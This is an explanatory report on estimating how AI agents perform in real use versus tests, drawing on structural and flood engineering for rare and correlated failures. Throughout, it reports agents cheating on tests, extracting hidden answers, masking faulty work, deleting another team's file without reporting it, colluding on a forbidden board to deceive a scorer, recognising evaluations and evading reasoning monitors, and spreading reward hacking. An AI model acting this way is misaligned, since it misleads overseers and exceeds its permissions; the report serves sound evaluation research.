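Testers tend to give a system clean inputs and run each task once or a few times, whereas users misspell words, leave out details and repeat requests days later. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured some of this difference by varying the conditions of ordinary tests. They ran 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 customer service tasks for a simulated airline. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed details such as the format of dates.

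For repeated runs, they scored consistency as:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if an agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0.04 if the agent succeeds in three runs out of five. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60 per cent of tasks and never completes the rest, while another succeeds three times out of five on every task. Both have an accuracy of 60 per cent, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.04. The first is much easier to deploy, because a manager can learn which tasks not to give it.

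The way a benchmark counts repeated tries can widen the gap. If the second agent's runs are independent, it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries but only an 8 per cent chance of succeeding all five times. A score that counts any success as a pass would greatly overstate the agent's reliability for a customer who needs it to work every time.

Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even as accuracy rose. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The study covers only two benchmarks with one agent set-up for each, so other set-ups might do better. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) supports the general point with a third benchmark, CORE-Bench, on which accuracy no longer distinguishes recent agents. It reports that agents with identical average accuracy can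 differ substantially in consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy under a disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Testers can measure this small part of a test-to-use ratio in the laboratory. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, but some lost much more accuracy than others when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

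A deployer can't safely multiply the ratios for separate disturbances to get the overall ratio. If rewording gives 0.90 and tool failures give 0.95, the product is about 0.86. But the true ratio could be 0.90 if both disturbances spoil the same tasks, or below 0.86 if the agent can handle either one alone but fails when both occur.

The study also left out attackers, as many ordinary tests do. A ratio measured with friendly users can't predict how the system will perform against someone trying to make it fail, and a public chatbot will have both kinds of user.

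A model can also raise its own score by cheating. In June, METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Real work seldom has a hidden answer to extract, so a score that counts such runs as successes will overstate the model's performance in use.

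### Why tests can also understate ability

Under-elicitation is a measurement error in which testers fail to draw out an ability the model has, perhaps because they wrote poor instructions, withheld a useful tool or stopped the run too early. It is like testing a pipe in a badly aligned machine and recording a crack at a load the pipe could otherwise withstand.

The Center for AI Safety takes several steps to avoid it on the Remote Labor Index. Each agent works on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and has up to 24 hours per project. The usual budget is $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent acts as a demanding client, inspecting the work and sending it back for revision. The center found that this improved results, because agents working alone overrated their own work.

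The best score on the index rose from 2.5 per cent at release to 15.8 per cent in less than a year. The newer models also had better set-ups, so the increase doesn't measure progress in the models alone. Part of the increase may come from abilities that older models already had but couldn't use with weaker set-ups.

Faulty tests can also understate ability. The airline benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used had 50 tasks, and earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. Accuracy rose significantly when the researchers used only the 26 sound tasks.

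The test-to-use ratio can therefore be above or below 1, and whether overestimating or underestimating a model is more dangerous depends on the ability. A firm that overestimates how well a model reads invoices will pay some of them late. A developer that underestimates how well a model can break into computers may release it without enough protection. Testers should equip the model as the deployer will when they test useful work, and as well as a capable attacker could when they test dangerous abilities.

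### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pipe, a language model can often recognize when it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said outright that it was being tested.

The ability seems to be growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he thinks such tests become more misleading over time.

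Tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or a real user. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Models also seem to register the difference without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, it picked out the test more than 70 per cent of the time for every model, though it may have been responding to differences in style.

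Recognising a test matters to the ratio only if it changes what the model does. On this the evidence conflicts:

- Knecht and colleagues, whose work *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises, found that behaviour hardly changes when reasoning models say they are being tested.
- In a quick experiment that peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls very tentative, one added sentence told the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57 to 53 per cent.
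- Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Test results can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

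The test-to-use ratio could account for this effect if it were the same for every model. A model that cheated five times as often in use as in tests would have a ratio of 5, which a pilot would reveal. But the two Fable versions suggest that the effect can change sharply between releases. Fable 5.2 cheated 4.9 times as often without the added sentence as with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated only 1.1 times as often. These are not true test-to-use ratios, because both conditions were tests and the experiment used a single task, but they are a reason not to reuse a ratio for a new version. In one case, an outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

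### Tests built from real use

One way to avoid the problem is to build the test from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an older model, removed the users' identities and cut each conversation off after a user's message. They had the unreleased model write the next reply and used another model to count the replies containing misbehavior. After the release, they repeated the count in real conversations with the new model. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

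Most forecasts came within two to five times the real rate. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For the types covered by OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, which are all forbidden content such as sexual material, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent using the difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 labelled the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

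The worst forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

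On average, the simulation also did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. But it gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. A deployer who is replacing one model with a similar one can therefore start from the old model's record in use, and use the simulation only to check what might be different.

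Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and call other systems, which is risky to let an untested agent do for real. The researchers had a language model invent the agent's tool responses instead. When they gave the model the original code, past tool responses and other aids, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts from a simulation of this kind, based on the company's internal coding work.

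Few deployers have a million old conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still small enough to separate common failures from uncommon ones. They tested this only for chat, and a firm deploying an agent would need some examples of its own real tasks.

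### A procedure for a small pilot

A deployer with only a small pilot, say 100 jobs, can still make a rough estimate for each kind of use:

1. Write down the grading standard and the lowest acceptable result before anyone sees the output. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing such minimums in advance.
2. Give the system the same instructions, tools, permissions and time limits in the test as in the pilot.
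3. Draw the pilot jobs at random from incoming work, including the messy ones, and have a person check each result before anyone relies on it.
4. Keep words such as "test" and "pilot" out of the instructions and file names.
5. Mix the test and pilot outputs together, and have the same people grade them without knowing which is which.
6. Repeat some jobs several times where this does no harm. Record how much the results vary and any forbidden actions the system attempted, even if a filter blocked them.
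7. Divide the pilot result by the test result, and state a range as well as a single figure.

The range matters because small samples are imprecise. If the model gets 95 of 100 invoices right, its true success rate could plausibly be from 89 to 98 per cent. With a test error rate of 1 per cent, errors in use would be about 2 to 11 times as common as in the test. The model got 16 of the 20 scans right, which gives a range of 58 to 92 per cent. The pilot can reveal a serious problem with scans, but it is too small to show how serious the problem is or to measure failures that happen once in thousands of jobs.

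Repeating a job adds less to the sample than testing a new one. Five runs on each of 20 invoices give 100 results but cover only 20 invoices. If the budget allows 100 runs, a deployer who wants to estimate the average success rate should use most of them on different invoices and a few on repeats to check consistency.

The deployer should use the whole range when choosing a margin. Taking the worst figure here and adding a large margin later would build in caution twice, the mistake FHWA found the consultants had made in the Mobile culvert study.

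### Signs that the ratio is wrong

The clearest warning is a new sample of real work that falls outside the range from the pilot. A deployer will see this only by continuing to grade real work after the pilot ends, and the grading itself can drift. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to agree with people on four earlier models. It then tried the judge on two newer ones:

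| Models | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, automated judge | Human ÷ automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 0.44 |

The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so a deployer who looked only at rankings would have missed the error. The center's explanation is that judging a 3D model requires opening it in the right software and inspecting it, which AI agents still do poorly. GPT-5.5 had masked one malformed 3D model with an attractive picture from an image generator. Human graders should therefore recheck a sample whenever the AI model changes.

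Small changes to the test can show, before deployment, whether the ratio is fragile. If rewording an instruction, adding a sentence about testing or counting cheating differently changes the score a lot, the ratio will change too. If a better tool or a longer time limit raises the score sharply, the original test understated what the model can do.

A pilot with no failures is weak evidence too. OpenAI cautions in its GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A deployer should also be suspicious of a ratio close to 1 for very different kinds of work. The model may be that steady, but the graders may have been lenient, or someone may have chosen pilot jobs because they resembled the test.

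## Estimating rare failures at the scale of real use

A pilot with no failures puts an upper bound on the system's likely failure rate, and that bound depends on the number of trials. A firm that will process a million invoices needs a far lower bound than a pilot of 100 jobs can provide.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its jobs, and one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through n jobs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that gives a culvert's chance of getting through n years without an exceedance. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have given a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

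(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials can't show how much lower. When the expected number of failures is one, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a million uses have a 95 per cent chance of producing no failures, testers would need about 58 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

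Engineers faced this limit long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as life-critical software needs. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Demonstrating that rate on a single computer would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

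Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

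A large developer can run 3 million short trials of a language model because it can run many copies at once. Grading them is harder, since a person who spends a minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Even 3 million trials are few compared with the use of the most popular systems. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance can still happen many times.

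### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures doesn't distinguish a system that nearly failed from one that was never close. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so testers can measure how close a model came to failing by asking it the same question many times.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When each model chose the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the models each gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent. Testing one answer per request would have missed both the size of the risk and the difference between the two models.

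The grader's errors could account for part of this. The grader was also a language model, and if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests even if the tested model never failed. The grader therefore has to raise false alarms less often than the tested model fails.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used near misses to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries than they tested. Their method has six steps:

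1. Choose a behaviour to forecast, and collect a sample of queries like those the model will meet in use.
2. For each query, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Rank the scores and keep the ten highest. The highest of 999 scores stands for the top 1 in 1,000 of all queries, the second highest for the top 2 in 1,000, and so on.
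5. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
6. Extend the line to S = 1 ÷ n. The score at that point, −(ln n + b) ÷ a, is roughly the highest to expect among n queries. Convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a set. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three families of curves, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line in step 5 is straight. They ignore the other scores because ordinary queries are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

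Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table, which uses invented numbers. Along the straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by 0.75, which gives the other rows.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
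| 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |

The worst query in the test would trigger the behaviour once in 1,000 tries, so testers who ran each query once would probably miss it. The worst query in a million would trigger it about once in 18 tries.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries draws out the behaviour when the model answers each query once. This chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries. It can be high even if no single query is very likely to draw out the behaviour, because many small chances add up.

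### How accurate the forecasts were

The first tests concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They measured the chance that each of four versions of Anthropic's Claude would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

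Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all sample sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. In most of these, both the forecast and the true probability were tiny, and the average difference between forecast and true probabilities was less than 0.02.

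Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten.

In the second set of tests, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked Claude multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest chance of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

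Checking for one exact sentence also misses answers that give the same instructions in other words, which a model can do in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key word anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

### The comparison with floods

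Hydrologists estimate large floods in nearly the same way, by extending a curve past the end of a stream's record. The formula in step 4, rank divided by one more than the number of observations, is standard in hydrology and gives the largest flood in a 50-year record a return period of 51 years. Elicitation probabilities also have the main advantage of a stream gauge, which measures a flow every year, even when there is no flood.

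The AI forecasts extrapolate much further from their data than flood estimates usually do. Forecasting 90,000 queries from 900 is like estimating the 5,000-year flood from 50 years of records, while road engineers usually stop at the 100-year or 500-year flood. AI researchers can partly justify this because they can run the 90,000 queries to check the forecast, while engineers can't observe 5,000 years of floods.

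Extrapolation is justified only over the range where it has been checked. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because testing millions or billions of queries would have cost too much. They think the line could continue to those numbers. But a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance. If the factor in the example above were 0.70 instead of 0.75, the forecast for a million queries would be 9.4 per cent instead of 5.4.

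Hydrologists can also use physics, for instance to model how rain runs off a hillside. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), weather models that learn only from data do worse than physical models on record-breaking events. Nobody has a comparable physical model of how a language model responds to a strange request.

The limit Jones and colleagues state most plainly is that their method accounts for growth in the number of queries but not for changes in the kind of queries. Attackers adapt their queries to the model, and users find new uses for it. These changes are the AI counterpart of nonstationarity in hydrology, and they make the forecast less reliable, just as using the climate of 50 years ago makes a flood estimate less reliable.

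### Later tests of the method

A forecast can fail even when the kinds of query stay the same, because a small sample may miss a rare kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of one prompt in a hundred million that makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores would then come only from common prompts, and a straight line fitted through them could not predict the effect of the rare ones. A river's flood record has the same problem if it contains only snowmelt floods but the largest floods come from hurricanes.

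Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts. Some of it is chance, because ten scores are a small sample. With the usual ranking formula, this chance error tends to make the forecast too high. The tail may also curve, which can push the forecast either way. A rare kind of query that the test set lacks always makes it too low.

They then tested the forecast on real prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050. Jones and colleagues had found forecasts too low only about a third of the time, but they generated the queries for each substance from a single instruction, so their queries were probably more alike than those of real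 users.

These results are strong evidence against using the forecast alone as a rating. However, the researchers tested only one behaviour in one collection of prompts, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. An earlier attempt without a constraint on the training improved the forecast but raised the model's highest chance of leaking the password from 11 per cent to over 50. A deployer should therefore check the failure rate as well as the accuracy of the forecast.

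### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach is to make failures more frequent on purpose and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered model, and gave each answer a weight:

weight = chance of the answer in the original model ÷ chance in the altered model

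Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. The original's estimated failure rate is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no failures.

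They also found that the failure rate depends heavily on how a request is worded. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. A failure rate for a single wording is therefore of little use, and a test needs many wordings of each request.

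Importance sampling gives the failure rate for the queries in the test, so it doesn't account for kinds of queries the test leaves out. But it can improve the inputs to a forecast. For this reason, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which describes a different way of estimating single rare events, calls the two approaches complementary.

The method of Angell and colleagues also needs access to the model's weights, which most deployers don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes one that doesn't need them. The paper notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, described in the previous section, loses resolution when events are rare enough. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. The danger is serious if the model is an agent that can break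 into computers, though minor if it is a chatbot that writes offensive words.

### What a published cheating rate means at a million runs

Some failures are common enough to count directly. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest of the 20 scores, at 0.8 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the highest as 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

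In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

A cheating rate of 0.8 per cent would mean 8,000 cases in a million runs, and a rate of 62.8 per cent would mean 628,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so a million runs could produce between 12,000 and 78,000 cases.

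These numbers apply only to a million runs of the same 25 scenarios in equal shares. An agent that cheated in one run in five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8 per cent. In a million runs, that agent would cheat 200,000 times for a firm whose work resembled that one scenario and never for a firm whose work resembled the others.

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure hazards and did not draw them at random from real work. Many ordinary jobs may offer no opportunity to cheat. If only one job in 100 offered one, and the agent cheated in 0.8 per cent of those, a million jobs would produce 80 cases of cheating instead of 8,000. The true number could also be higher, because real work may contain temptations that the scenarios omit. The confidence interval accounts for neither possibility, since it describes only how the score might vary for scenarios like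 the ones Gray Swan chose.

Instructions also change the rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33 per cent of runs with the ordinary instructions and 8.5 per cent with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, although four models cheated more when told not to. The task matters at least as much. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1 per cent on Gray Swan's scenarios, but in peralice's one-task experiment it cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the added sentence about testing.

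UK AISI treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases. Agents that recognize they are being tested might also cheat more or less often than they otherwise would.

Gray Swan's scores are therefore more useful for comparing models, and for learning what kinds of cheating to look for, than for predicting how many failures will occur. A deployer can measure a rate near 0.8 per cent by checking 3,000 randomly chosen jobs from its own work. It would expect to find about 24 cases, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.5 and 1.2 per cent.

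### Failures that arrive together

The 3 ÷ n bound assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws. A new date format, a faulty update or a newly published jailbreak can affect all of them on the same day.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each of which does one job a day and fails on one job in 1,000. The average is one failure a day. The copies might fail independently. They might fall into ten groups of 100, with every copy in a group failing on the same days, or all 1,000 might fail together. Over 1,000 days, the company could expect roughly this:

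| How failures arrive | Average failures per day | Days with no failure | Typical worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 368 | 5 or 6 failures |
| In groups of 100 | 1 | 990 | 100 failures |
| All together | 1 | 999 | 1,000 failures |

A support team that can repair ten failures a day could easily handle the first pattern. The same team would have nothing to do for years under the last pattern, and then would have a backlog that takes 100 days to clear.

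Shared failures also make a clean record less informative. If all the copies fail together, the company has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in its first 1,000 days. Applying the 3 ÷ n rule to the million jobs done in that time would then give an upper bound of 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than the true rate of 1 in 1,000. The rule requires independent trials, and the company has observed only 1,000 of them, one per day, so the correct bound is 3 in 1,000, which is above the true rate.

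Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Users ask different things, and even identical copies may answer the same question differently because of the randomness in their choice of words. A rough way to adjust for partial dependence is:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of copies working on the same day, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, a million jobs provide as much information as about 91,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 in a million to about 33 in a million. Estimating ρ requires records of failures by day and by model version, not just a total.

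Agents can also pick up failures from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34 per cent of agents cheated. A rate measured on agents working alone can therefore be far too low for a team.

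Faisal describes a similar case outside Vaid's experiments. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Because the agents were communicating, they can't sensibly be counted as 1,200 independent trials.

Using models from several developers may reduce the problem, but a deployer can't assume that the models fail independently. Butler and Finelli made this objection to running several separately written programs side by side, because programmers working apart can make the same mistakes. AI developers train on much of the same public text, so their models may also share flaws.

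Culverts also fail together. Tropical Storm Irene damaged or destroyed nearly 1,000 of them in Vermont in two days, and a road agency that treated those failures as independent would badly misjudge its risk. The difference from AI is one of degree. A storm covers a limited area, and many culverts inside it survive because they differ in width, age and the streams they carry, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy, wherever it runs. A company that uses the same model in every office therefore lacks the protection of an agency with culverts in several river basins, which will seldom lose them all at once.

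## Choosing the size of the margin

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures will come one at a time or a thousand at once. A factor of safety has a similar weakness, because it compares one figure for capacity with one for load and leaves out how much either can vary.

### Why the spread matters

TU Delft's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Design* explains that a structure has some chance of failing if its load or resistance can vary. Engineers usually describe this variation by its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

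The reliability index, β, compares the average safety margin with the spread of that margin:

β = (mean capacity − mean load) ÷ √(variance of load + variance of capacity)

(This β has no connection with the slope of METR's time-horizon curve, which statisticians write with the same letter.) If load and capacity vary independently and both follow a bell curve, β gives the chance of failure. The factor of safety is 1.5 in every row of this table, with a mean load of 1.0 and a mean capacity of 1.5:

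| Standard deviation of load | Standard deviation of capacity | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4 in a million |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 2 per cent |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 12 per cent |

Doubling the load's standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4 makes failure about five times as likely at the same safety factor. The engineer would have to raise the factor to about 1.85 to bring the chance of failure back to 2 per cent.

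*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* takes this reasoning to its conclusion by treating the safety factor as a statistical distribution. On this view, a single value has engineering significance only as a measure of where the distribution lies, and the probability of failure would be the only rational measure of safety.

Two firms that buy the same AI model can have the same safety factor but different failure rates. Suppose the model can read invoices of up to 40 pages on average, and this limit has a standard deviation of 5 pages across kinds of invoice. Both firms' invoices average 20 pages, so both have a safety factor of 2. If the first firm's invoices have a standard deviation of 5 pages, about one in 430 will be too long for the model. If the second firm's have a standard deviation of 15 pages, about one in ten will be. These figures are rough because real page counts don't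 follow a bell curve, but the second firm clearly needs a larger factor.

### Target reliabilities

Structural codes set targets for β according to how much harm a failure would do. The European standard EN 1990, in its 2002 edition, recommends these minimums against collapse over 50 years:

| Consequences of failure | Example | Minimum β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Farm building | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
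| Medium | Home or office | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| High | Grandstand or concert hall | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

For damage that only makes an ordinary building less useful, such as permanent cracking, the target β drops to 1.5, or about a 7 per cent chance of such damage. The standard also cautions that β may not match how often structures actually fail, which depends heavily on human error.

An AI deployer could also set stricter targets for more harmful failures, but would have trouble showing that a system met them. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing a failure rate below 1 in 14,000 takes about 42,000 independent trials without a failure. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of office buildings without testing that many, because they can measure the strength of steel and the weight of snow, then use physical theory to calculate how often snow will cause a collapse. Deployers lack a comparable theory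 for language models.

Even engineers don't rely entirely on the calculation. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) notes that the probabilistic approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers currently also use other safety concepts, such as robust design and quality assurance.

### Factors or probabilities

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives a reason for this. In standard accounts of structural mechanics, a safety factor covers five sources of failure:

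- loads higher than the designer foresaw;
- materials worse than the designer foresaw;
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
- ways of failing that nobody knows about;
- human error, for example in the design.

Engineers can often calculate the reliability index β from statistics they collect on loads and materials, but they can't collect statistics on a mistake in their theory or a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

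Data on loads and materials are also sparse at the extremes. A few hundred measurements might not be enough to tell whether a load or a material's strength follows a bell curve or a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail. The choice of curve hardly matters near the average but matters greatly in the tail. In the middle row of the first table, switching from bell curves to lognormal curves with the same averages and standard deviations raises the chance of failure only from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent. But if the engineer also raises the mean capacity to 2.0, the same switch raises the chance from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,500.

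A probability calculation also can't easily account for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of failure at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is mistaken and the risk is really 1 in 10. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Hansson gives the example of a ship that analysts calculate is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because an error in the calculation could be disastrous.

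Designers also can't put a probability on how people will react. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drive faster or brake later. Staff who find that an AI system is usually right may likewise check its work less. The system's record from the pilot won't show this, because staff checked everything then.

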